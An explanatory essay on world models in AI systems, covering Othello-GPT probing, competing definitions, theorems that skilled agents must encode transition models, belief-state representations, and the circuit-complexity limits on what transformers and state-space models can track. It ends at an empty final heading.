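# World models in AI systems: whether they form, how architecture shapes them, and what they do to behaviour

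## What counts as a world model

A world model is an internal representation of some part of the world that a system uses to predict what will happen or to choose what to do. AI researchers use the term for structures that form inside a language model during training, and for simulators that engineers build to let a robot or game-playing program try out its moves. They disagree about how much a system must have for the term to apply.

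The board game Othello is the usual test case. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the other player's discs between the new disc and another of the mover's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves such as E3, D3, C4, without giving it the rules or the layout of the board. Othello-GPT almost always names a legal next move. To do that, it needs some record of where the pieces stand, or some substitute for one, because the legality of a move depends on the colours of the discs around it, and a disc may have changed colour several times since it was placed.

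Kenneth Li, who led that experiment, retold it as a parable in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023). A crow outside a window hears two people call out their Othello moves and begins to call legal moves of its own. The players later find two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like their board. One of them distracts the crow and rearranges the seeds, and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Finding the seeds corresponds to using a *probe*, a simple predictor trained to read a property of the world from a network's internal activity. Rearranging them corresponds to an *intervention*, in which researchers change that activity and check whether the output changes as predicted.

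### The parts of a language model

A language model predicts text the way Othello-GPT predicts moves. Engineers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train a network to predict each token from the ones before it. Othello-GPT has 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, which are occupied when the game starts. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which computes new lists from the previous ones. The numbers that the layers compute for a given input are called activations. The network uses the final activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. During training, a program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers it multiplies by in these computations, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

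A network's architecture is the fixed plan of its computation. In a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, each position in the sequence draws on the activations at earlier positions, so the full list of moves so far remains available. The number of layers is fixed, at eight in Othello-GPT. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, which has to hold whatever information later predictions will need. Neither architecture specifies a board, and neither does the training objective. If the activations do represent a board, that representation formed because it helped to predict moves.

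### From Craik to machine learning

The psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that thinking works through an inner model of the world. A person translates outside events into symbols, works from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. An engineer can therefore work out whether a bridge will bear a train without building it. Craik defined a model as any physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His example is Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines several oscillations into one that matches the height of the tide. An animal with a small-scale model of its surroundings and its own possible actions could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose. Craik added that every such model is an analogy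 and must break down at some point.

Early AI programmers wrote their models by hand. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) describes SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s that answered questions about blocks on a table from a built-in description of them. Such descriptions did not scale up to more realistic settings. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave up on them, and argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, because a robot that can look again has little need for a stored description that may be out of date. His objection is good when looking is easy, but it has less force for a network that receives only a list of a game's moves and cannot see the board.

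With machine learning, a system could learn a model, which saved people the work of writing one by hand. *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun and Moeller, 1990) trained a neural network to model an unknown environment by interacting with it, then chained copies of the model together to improve a plan before carrying it out. Thrun and Moeller tried the method on a robotics task and on balancing a pole. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) brought the term back into wide use, drawing on a series of papers Schmidhuber began in 1990.

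### Two senses of the term

Ha and Schmidhuber's system for playing simple video games has three parts. A vision network compresses each frame into a short code. A recurrent network predicts the next code from the present one, its own memory and the action taken. A controller then picks the action. In their car-racing game, the first two parts make up the world model and together have about 4.8 million weights, while the controller has 867. A world model in this sense is a component that engineers place in the system, train to predict, and can run on its own as a substitute for the game.

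Most people who now build world models use the term in roughly this sense, including Yann LeCun, whose research programme puts a predictive module at the centre of an agent. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines them as internal simulators that learn an environment's structure and dynamics. *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), from the company World Labs, divides the field by the three functions in its title.

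Researchers who study language models usually use "world model" to mean a representation that formed without anyone designing it and that researchers have to find, rather than a simulator that engineers built. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, note that a network its engineers call a world model need not contain one in the sense they define. For example, a video generator might produce convincing frames without any compact internal record of where the objects are.

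*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) still calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and defines a world model broadly as a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. This definition is useful for surveying the field but too broad to settle whether a particular network has a world model, since almost any competent network captures some aspect of its environment.

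### State and transition

Separating state from change, as control theory does, clears up much of the confusion. In Zhu's notation, an environment is in a state *s*ₜ at time *t*, an agent takes an action *a*ₜ, and the next state follows with probability *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). The agent may observe only part of the state. In Othello, the state is the content of the 64 squares and whose turn it is, the action is a move, and the rule of change is that a move adds a disc and flips the ones it traps.

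A *state representation* is internal activity that encodes the current state of the world. A *transition model* is internal machinery that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A network may have a state representation without a transition model. For example, a transformer with every move of a game in its input could represent each position correctly by working it out from scratch every turn, without ever applying a rule that leads from one position to the next. Conversely, a correct transition model gives wrong predictions when it starts from a wrong state.

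The computer scientist Jacob Andreas arranged models on a scale according to the questions they can answer. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) illustrates the scale with the solar system. A lookup table holds memorised answers to a fixed set of questions. A map, which is a state representation, shows which planet is nearest the Sun but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, gives tomorrow's positions but can only follow a fixed course. Only a simulator that includes the forces can predict the effects of a hypothetical change, such as how the Earth's orbit would differ if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

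### Criteria for a model inside a network

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg wanted a definition that an experiment could test. They confined it to states and left the effects of actions to later work. Their scheme relates a world, the data that someone observes from it, a network's activations and a model:

```
data  --- early layers --->  activations  --- later layers --->  output
  ^                               |
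  | observation                   | simple map
  |                               v
world ------ modelling ------>  model
```

One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a living room, the data are pictures from the robot's camera, and the output drives the motors. The model is the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains this model if a simple map takes its activations to a position on the plan, and if going from room to camera to activations to plan gives the same position as reading it off the room directly. "Simple" usually means linear, meaning that each coordinate on the plan is a weighted sum of activations.

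Without some limit on what the map can compute, the definition would be trivial to satisfy, because the map could work out the state of the world itself. Mitchell (2025) makes this point about Othello-GPT in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. If the activations held only a compressed copy of the move list, a sufficiently powerful probe could unpack the list and calculate the board from it, so the probe's success wouldn't show that Othello-GPT had computed the board.

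A simple map is not enough either, because the raw data may already contain the answer. A square on the Othello board is occupied if its token has appeared in the list of moves, so a probe that reads occupancy from the activations reveals nothing about what the network has computed. But a disc's colour depends on every later move that flipped it, and in general it can't be computed as a weighted sum of the moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore call a model *learned* only if no equally simple map leads to it from the data.

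This condition excludes more than one might expect. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear representation of, for example, which capital belongs to which country, so finding that representation inside a language model does not prove that the network computed it. More surprisingly, Floris Takens proved that if a smooth dynamical system has *n* dimensions and an observer records just one quantity from it over time, then under mild conditions any 2*n* + 1 successive readings are enough to reconstruct a smoothly distorted copy of the whole system's motion. A network that seems to have discovered the hidden dimensions may therefore only have passed on its input. Researchers can check for this by replacing the trained layers with random ones and seeing whether an equally simple map still recovers the same structure.

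A network's output can also reveal what the network represents. For example, a network trained to label reviews as positive or negative will represent sentiment somewhere. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a model *emergent* only if no simple mapping could recover it from the output.

Their remaining condition is that the network must use the model. Suppose half of the activations encode the board perfectly, but the later layers read only the other half. A probe would find the board, but this would be an inert representation, with no effect on the moves. Researchers intervene on the activations to rule this out. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite a recurrent network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether the writer was pleased. When the researchers held that unit at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when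 they held it at one, the text turned positive. The unit is a causal model of one aspect of the world, but it is incomplete because a writer's mood does not determine the next letter.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg do not expect exact equality in the scheme, and a good but imperfect match leaves room for other mechanisms operating alongside the model. They also allow for *local* world models, which operate only on some inputs, such as stories about one kind of situation. They suspect that researchers will find at most local world models in general-purpose systems. The experimenter must decide which maps count as simple, and two laboratories that choose differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same activations.

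### Judging a model by its outputs

A rival definition depends on which continuations a network allows, not on its activations. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games, street networks and some logic puzzles. A network has recovered such a world if, after any valid sequence, it allows exactly the continuations that the world allows from the resulting state. Sequences that lead to the same state must therefore have the same continuations, and sequences that lead to different states must differ in at least one continuation, though the difference may appear only in a long one.

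The last clause matters because most earlier tests checked only one step ahead. Vafa and colleagues use a game they call cumulative Connect-4 to show how such tests can mislead. Players drop discs into seven columns, each *n* discs high, until the grid is full, and a move is legal if its column has room. With *n* = 1,000, a program that names a column at random names a legal move in more than 99% of states, though it contains no information about the board. Suppose one board has 997 discs in the first column and another has 990. Every next move is legal on both. The boards differ only after three more discs have gone into that column, when a fourth is illegal on the first board but still legal on the second. Vafa and colleagues prove that perfect prediction of legal next moves in every state would amount to full recovery of the world. Nearly perfect prediction, however, may be compatible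 with almost no recovery.

This approach is also partly arbitrary, because language models give every token at least a tiny probability and the tester must choose a threshold above which a continuation counts as allowed.

A system can meet one of the two definitions but not the other. A table listing every possible sequence of moves in noughts and crosses, with the resulting board beside each, would pass a behavioural test. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deny that such a table has a model of the game, which is partly why they chose to look inside networks. The reverse can also happen. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes, and the models' activations appeared to encode the car's location even though their outputs fitted no coherent map of Manhattan.

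A likely explanation for such a mixture is a *bag of heuristics*, a large collection of narrow rules that together give right answers without a single coherent model. Mitchell describes two rules that a group of student researchers found in single units of Othello-GPT. If A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the first rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to a particular player. The second marks B4 as empty if its token does not appear before A4 in the list of moves. Some of the network's rules are sometimes wrong and some contradict each other, but together they nearly always give the correct board.

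A bag of heuristics can sometimes also be a world model, though people often frame the debate as a choice between the two. If thousands of small rules compute the board, the result can still be a state representation by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's criteria, as long as a simple map reads it and the later layers use it. Mitchell asks for a compressed model that captures causes and carries over to new situations, and the rules don't meet that standard. On a ten-by-ten Othello board, a general rule for flipping trapped discs would still work, but a rule about A4, B4 and C4 would not apply to the new squares.

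## Whether skilled prediction or action requires a world model: the theorems

Experiments can show that a particular network formed a world model, but not that it had to. A theorem can establish that every system meeting its premises must form one, but the result applies to real systems only if they meet those premises.

The oldest such result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. A regulator is a device that responds to a changing system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) proved that any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must share the structure of the system it regulates.

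The proof is weaker than the title suggests. A regulator counts as successful if the outcome varies as little as possible. If two heater settings would work equally well at a given temperature, a regulator that alternated between them would be needlessly complicated, so the simplest successful regulator has one setting for each temperature. Conant and Ashby treat this mapping from states to actions as a model of the room. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the argument shows only that the regulator's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is deterministic. A list of heater settings contains no forecast of how the room's temperature will change. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the proof doesn't cover regulators that are equally successful but more complex than necessary.

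Neural networks seldom satisfy the theorem's premises. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that the theorem assumes the regulator has full information about the system's state and that fixed rules govern the responses. A robot's network receives only what its camera captures, and the network's response may depend on earlier images. Training also does not search for the simplest successful network.

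Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement with weaker premises, for deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. An observer chooses which conditions count as good, such as a room between 19 and 25 °C. If the agent can keep conditions good indefinitely from some starting point, the observer can interpret each of its internal states as a belief about the environment, and these beliefs change consistently as sensor readings arrive. But the model may be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues account for simple robots that do their job with no apparent model. The model also depends on the observer's choices, so a different observer might attribute different beliefs to the same machine.

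### Recovering a transition model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, consider an agent that can pursue many goals. Its environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a probability *p* that never changes, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and its policy is deterministic. They define a world model as a transition model, an estimate of *p* for every combination of state, action and next state.

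A goal is a condition that the agent must bring about now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be alternatives, or they can form a sequence, whose *depth* is the number of goals in it. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine, through a series of operations that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely each is to work, so a competent robot's choice carries information about those probabilities.

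The theorem allows for an imperfect agent. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's *failure rate*. If the best possible chance is 80% and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's internal workings or training.

The proof estimates *p* by offering the agent a pair of bets. In both, the agent must go to state *s* and take action *a* a fixed number of times, returning to *s* after each trial. It wins one bet if the result is *s*′ at most *k* times, and the other if the result is *s*′ more than *k* times. Its opening move commits it to one of the bets. Nothing it does afterwards can change the odds of a trial, so the best it can do is choose the likelier bet. With ten trials and *p* = 0.3, the odds are:

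| *k* | Chance of at most *k* | Chance of more than *k* | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than *k* |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | more than *k* |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most *k* |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most *k* |

A perfect agent changes its bet at *k* = 3, which gives the probability in question, 0.3. A researcher can find the switch point by asking the agent for its opening move at each value of *k*, without running any trials. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may take the worse bet whenever that bet's chance of winning is at least half that of the better one. It might therefore switch at 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4.

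Each trial adds two goals to the sequence (reaching *s* and taking *a*, then getting the right result) and the opening move adds one, so 25 trials make a depth of 51. If *p̂* is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an optimal agent, the bound is 0.10 at *n* = 51 and 0.05 at *n* = 201, which is 100 trials. Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. With δ = 0.9, the bound reaches 0.05 at *n* = 2,001. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If *p* is 0.01, the bound at *n* = 51 is about 0.02 even for an optimal agent, which is twice the probability itself, so an agent can meet the standard with almost no information about unlikely outcomes.

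A second theorem covers short-sighted agents, whose goals must be met right after the first action. Even if such an agent's choices are always optimal, they may reveal nothing about the value of any transition probability. If all actions have the same effect, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so no record of choices can rule that case out. If the actions have different effects, the choices rank them, but a ranking is consistent with any value of *p*. The theorem shows that short-sighted agents can do without a transition model, not that they lack one.

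### The experiment and the change of title

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents at each amount, and then recovered the transition probabilities with a simplified version of the method. With goals of depth up to 50, the mean error was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Raising the maximum depth to 600 lowered these errors only to 0.155 and 0.031. The error may have levelled off because the method was by then recovering the agents' mistaken estimates, which deeper goals cannot correct.

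All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, which suggests that the method tolerates uneven competence. But the agents were model-based, meaning that each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to plan. The procedure recovered these estimates from the agents' choices alone. The experiment therefore shows that the extraction works when an agent has a model, but not whether an agent built without one would acquire it.

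The paper appeared in the conference proceedings as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). The later version is titled *General agents contain world models* and adds Alexis Bellot as an author. Its abstract makes the same central claim, that a sufficiently general agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment. "Contain" fits the proof better, because Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

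### Changed conditions and causes

This theorem assumes fixed transition probabilities. An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), covers agents whose world changes. It proves that an agent that keeps its losses small across a large set of changes in conditions must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. If the agent is optimal, the model is exact.

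Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals in one unchanging world. Suppose a robot's state includes whether there is smoke in the kitchen and whether the alarm is ringing. To plan in a house that never changes, the robot needs to know how likely each combination is after each action. It doesn't need to know that smoke sets off the alarm and not the reverse, because almost any set of such probabilities is compatible with either direction. The direction matters if someone takes out the alarm's battery, because a robot that has it backwards will take the silence to mean that smoke has become less likely.

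### Prediction and belief states

Language models learn by predicting the next token. A model that gives the right probabilities trivially has a transition model of text, because those probabilities are one. The important question is whether it must also represent the hidden process that produced the text.

A coin shows what such a representation would contain. Someone picks one of two coins at random, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and then keeps flipping it. Before the first flip, the probability that it is the heads-heavy coin is 0.5. After a head, Bayes' rule gives

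0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

and a tail on the next flip brings it back to 0.5. This probability is the observer's *belief state*: how likely each hidden possibility is, given everything seen so far. It depends only on how many more heads than tails have come up, so the observer can forget the order of the flips without predicting any worse.

A perfect predictor must therefore respond to the belief state, but whether it has to store that state depends on its architecture. A recurrent network carries nothing forward except its memory. If two histories with different futures left it with the same memory, it would eventually predict wrongly after one of them, so a perfect recurrent predictor's memory must differ between the two. A transformer can instead attend to all the earlier flips and recount them for each prediction.

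The coin would make a poor experiment because the predicted chance of heads is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the belief, so a probe that found the belief inside a network would only be finding the prediction. Shai and colleagues (2024) used richer processes called hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. With three hidden states, a belief is a set of three probabilities that add up to one, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. According to *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), they trained small transformers on the tokens and found linear maps from the activations to these beliefs. They also tested a case where different hidden situations give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones.

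The grid-walker study applied the idea to a spatial world. In its simplest version, a walker makes 20 moves on a square grid and must finish where it started, with every path that does so equally likely. The networks saw up to eight moves and learned to predict the next one. The exact probabilities are known. For example, a walker four squares to the right of its target with 12 moves left goes left with probability 4/9, right with probability 1/9, and up or down with probability 2/9 each. Position and time together are enough to predict the whole future, but predicting only the next move often requires less information. A walker that is back at its target is equally likely to go in any direction, whether it has made two moves or eight.

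In other versions, the walker had two possible endpoints, or obstacles blocked some squares. The researchers placed the obstacles so that on three squares the walker could only go up or down, with equal probability, and only one of the three was the target. They could then test whether a network distinguishes squares that have the same probabilities for the next move.

Transformers with one or two layers learned to predict as well as possible. Just after attention, the step in which each point in the sequence draws on earlier ones, a linear probe could recover the walker's coordinates divided by the number of moves, and the logarithm of the number of moves. These activations had nearly the same geometry in all versions, with similarity scores of 0.95 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The later part of the network turned them into next-move probabilities for each version. Recurrent networks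 trained on the same data predicted equally well, so they must also have tracked position and time, but they had no separate stage for representing them.

The finding is weaker evidence for a learned model than it may seem. A walker's position is the sum of its moves. Dividing that sum by the number of moves gives the average move, which attention can compute in one step. An equally simple probe could therefore read position from the list of moves, so position would fail the test that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set for a learned model. The transformer still picked out position and kept more information about it than predicting the next move required.

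### Why training might favour a world model

A network can often fit its training data in many ways, only some of which involve representing the hidden state. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) ask when a preference for simple solutions would lead a learner to represent it. They define learning a world model as recovering the hidden variables behind the data, up to a simple transformation, so their subject is state representations. They start from the known problem that, without further assumptions, the data cannot identify the true hidden variables because others fit equally well.

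They write all quantities as strings of +1s and −1s and measure a function's complexity by its *degree*, the largest number of inputs it multiplies together in one term, so the product of three inputs has degree 3. They assume the learner minimises the total degree of everything it computes. Under this assumption, a direct solution to a single task is never more complex than one that first works out the hidden variables, because a full representation may include things the task does not need.

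A learner with many tasks can build the representation once and reuse it. If there are *d* hidden variables, building it adds at most *d*² to the total degree, so the representation lowers the total once the savings on the separate tasks add up to more than that. With ten hidden variables and a saving of 4 per task, 26 tasks are enough. Under further conditions, Zhang and colleagues prove that such a learner recovers the true hidden variables, though the result is sensitive to the architecture. Predicting text involves many different tasks at once, so the argument may apply to language models. However, it assumes a bias toward low degree, and real training only approximates a search for the lowest degree.

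### Information in the policy and parts inside the network

The main objection to the theorem on general agents is that a model someone can calculate from an agent's behaviour need not be part of the agent. For example, the theorem applies to a table that lists the best action for every goal and history. A researcher could extract accurate transition probabilities from the table, even though nothing in it represents those probabilities or computes with them.

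Richens and colleagues reply that their claim is about the information in the policy. Their procedure is the same for every agent and environment and is not trained on the transition probabilities, so whatever it recovers about them must come from the policy. Results from a probe are more ambiguous, because the probe may learn part of the model during its own training. The procedure does need a list of the environment's states, since its goals are defined in terms of them, but it is given no information about how one state leads to another.

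This reply is sound, and it also shows how much the result depends on the choice of goals. An agent could pass the test by storing, for each transition, the value of *k* at which to switch bets, which is the transition probability in another form. Pursuing the proof's goals well nearly amounts to reporting that probability, so it is not surprising that an agent that does so encodes it. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, makes a similar observation about an extended version of the proof, in which an agent that chooses the right bet can then act at random and still do as well as possible. It only has to work out which bet is more likely to succeed. Skill at ordinary tasks, such as booking a flight, does not obviously include skill at these goals.

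Some readers have taken the theorem to mean more than this. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a language model trained to simulate the environments that software agents work in, cites it as establishing world models "not merely as useful but as necessary" for general-purpose agents. The theorem does imply that a general agent must learn what such a simulator would contain, which gives some encouragement to people who build them, but it doesn't imply that the agent needs the simulator as a separate component.

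### The assumptions that language models break

A language model that acts as an agent violates most of the premises. It usually picks its tokens partly at random, and it sees only the text or images that reach it. Cifuentes extends the result to both cases. The proof for random policies requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would fail exactly half the time and its choices would reveal nothing. The proof for partly hidden worlds holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent may achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals refer to observations instead, as a user's instructions to a language model often do in practice, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. Cifuentes also notes that the result might fail if goals had to be achieved quickly, since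 wandering at random would then no longer be good enough.

Other premises remain in both versions. Every state must be reachable from every other, but an agent cannot unsend an email or return a conversation to its first line. The transition probabilities must stay the same, while websites and software change. The agent's failure rate must also be limited on every goal the proof uses, including the improbable ones. For a bound of 0.10 on a single even-odds transition, the agent must be competent at bets on 25 repetitions of the same action, for every value of *k*. A researcher would have to establish that competence before applying the theorem to a particular language model.

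## What different architectures can keep track of: the theory

A skilled agent may need to know the current state of its world, but its network must also be able to work out that state from what it has seen, and some architectures are better suited to this than others. Theorists study the problem using toy worlds with trivial rules. The difficulty is in applying the rules many times in a row, so this work concerns a world model's state representation.

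### Five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps two of them at a time:

| Shuffle | Row of cups afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Swap positions 2 and 4 | C D E B A |

The order of the shuffles matters. If the first two swaps happened in reverse order, cup A would end up in position 3 instead of position 5, so counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough. The obvious method is to remember the current row and update it after every shuffle. This method is serial, because it takes one step per shuffle and no step can begin until the previous one has finished.

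Tracking the order of five cups as they are shuffled suits a recurrent network. Its memory has to distinguish only the 120 possible orders, and it applies the same update at every token. A 12-layer transformer processes all the shuffles at once, in 12 rounds of computation, however many shuffles there are.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, show that the same problem arises in stories where people trade coins and in Python programs that swap the entries of a list. They also construct a version in chess. A black rook and four black queens stand side by side on the back rank, and a fixed series of twelve moves swaps two of them, with White moving a piece back and forth in between. A network that could follow every such game could also follow the cups. The proof depends on a notation that gives only the starting square and destination of each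 move. Standard notation also gives the type of piece, which may make the task easier.

### How a shallow network can catch up

A transformer need not spend a whole layer on each shuffle. Two shuffles in a row amount to one more complicated shuffle, and a network can work out what that is without knowing where the cups stood beforehand. It can therefore combine shuffles 1 and 2 at the same time as 3 and 4, and then combine the results:

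```
input      1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8
round 1    [1-2]     [3-4]     [5-6]     [7-8]
round 2    [   1-4   ]         [   5-8   ]
round 3    [            1-8              ]
```

Each extra round doubles the length that the network can handle. Ten rounds cover 1,024 shuffles, and twenty cover more than a million.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, call this a *shortcut*, meaning a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. They also require the network's width to stay moderate, to exclude giant lookup tables. For ten shuffles, each with 120 possible rearrangements, such a table would need about 6 × 10²⁰ entries. They prove that shortcuts with logarithmic depth, like the one in the diagram, exist for every *finite automaton*. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states and a fixed rule that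 gives the next state from the current state and the latest input.

A network that uses this shortcut ends with a correct representation of the state, but its middle layers encode the combined effects of stretches of shuffles, not the positions of the cups. A researcher who probed only those layers for the positions might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the network was not tracking the cups.

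### Why three cups are easier than five

A transformer can track some automata with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. In the simplest case, a light switch, one layer is enough. Its attention can count the flips, and the rest of the layer checks whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues also prove that two layers are enough to track a walker on a line between two walls. The network finds the walker's most recent contact with a wall and works out the position from there.

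Tracking three cups also reduces to counting. If the cups sit at the corners of a triangular tray, every shuffle has the same effect as turning the tray by zero, one or two thirds of a circle, with or without flipping it over. A flip reverses the direction of later turns, so a third of a turn, a flip, and another third of a turn the same way leave only the flip. To find the final arrangement, a network counts the flips and adds up the turns in thirds, giving each turn a plus or minus sign depending on whether the number of flips before it is even or odd. It then takes the remainder after dividing the total by three. It can do this in a few layers for any number of shuffles.

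Mathematicians call an automaton *solvable* if it breaks down into counters and resettable memories. Liu and colleagues use a theorem that Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 to break down every solvable automaton this way, then build a transformer that simulates it with a depth that doesn't depend on the length of the input. The construction is impractical because one of the transformer's widths grows doubly exponentially with the number of states.

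Shuffles of five cups do not break down in this way. The computer scientist David Barrington showed in the 1980s that they can carry out logic. His method is to perform one shuffle, *a*, then another, *b*, then undo *a*, then undo *b*. If *a* and its undoing are left out, *b* and its undoing cancel, and the cups end where they began. The same happens if *b* and its undoing are left out. The cups can end up in a new order only if both shuffles are present, so the series computes a logical AND. With five cups, *a* and *b* can be chosen so that the net result can itself serve as *a* or *b* in a longer series, which allows ANDs to be nested to any depth. With three cups, the net result is always a turn of the tray. Turns give the same result in either order, so at the next level of nesting they cancel and the cups end where they began.

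A network that could follow five cups through any series of shuffles could also evaluate any formula made of ANDs, ORs and NOTs. Researchers think a network of fixed depth cannot evaluate all such formulas.

### The assumption behind the limit

The formal statement uses two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates may be AND, OR, NOT or threshold gates, where a threshold gate switches on when at least a given number of its inputs are on. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. It includes everything in TC⁰, and following five cups is among its hardest problems.

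William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the number of digits in their activations grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no such transformer of moderate width can track five cups through series of swaps of every length. If they are the same, a fixed-depth solution exists, though it might be far too wide to build.

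Most complexity theorists believe the classes differ, but nobody appears to have proved it. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems, still listed the question as open on 10 August 2026. Known lower bounds are weak. For the light-switch problem with *n* inputs, theorists have proved that a threshold circuit of depth *d* needs about *n* to the power 1 + 2.41⁻ᵈ wires. At depth five this is *n*^1.012, barely more than one wire per input. Proving that evaluating formulas needs at least *n*^(1+ε) wires, with the same positive ε at every depth, would show that the classes differ.

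In November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow concludes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, which include TC⁰ and NC¹.

Even if the assumption is true, the limit matters less in practice than it may seem to, because it applies to models that must give the right answer every time on series of unlimited length. An Othello game ends within 60 moves. A language model with several dozen layers has enough rounds, in principle, to follow five cups through any series that fits in its context window, if training finds the shortcut and the layers aren't needed for other work. Ordinary text is also easier to track than a list of swaps. If a story restates who is holding the coin, a model can look back to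 that sentence and ignore the earlier trades.

### Why many state-space models share the limit

State-space models carry a memory forward as recurrent networks do, and their designers hoped that they would follow a changing state better than transformers. In the notation of Merrill and colleagues, a layer updates its memory *h* at each token *x* by the rule

*h*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ*h*ᵢ₋₁ + *B*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

The matrix *A*ᵢ determines what happens to the old memory, and *B*ᵢ determines how the new token enters it. This looks serial, but the update is linear, so anyone can write out the memory after three tokens as a sum:

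*h*₃ = *A*₃*A*₂*B*₁*x*₁ + *A*₃*B*₂*x*₂ + *B*₃*x*₃

A computer can calculate the products and add them up in parallel, which makes these models quick to train but also limits them. In S4, an early model of this kind, *A* is the same for every token, so the products are powers of one matrix. In Mamba, a later and more popular model, *A* depends on the token but is diagonal, so each number in the memory is multiplied by its own factor and never mixes with the others. These factors give the same product in any order, but the cups are hard to track because the order of the shuffles matters.

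Merrill and colleagues prove that TC⁰ circuits can compute both kinds of product. S4 and Mamba therefore have the same limit as transformers when the number of layers is fixed. Albert Gu and colleagues had earlier shown that linear models of this type could simulate any recurrent network, but their argument relied on an unlimited number of layers. Hybrid models that alternate attention with Mamba layers also have this limit, because a fixed number of TC⁰ computations in sequence is still a TC⁰ computation.

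### Changes that lift the limit

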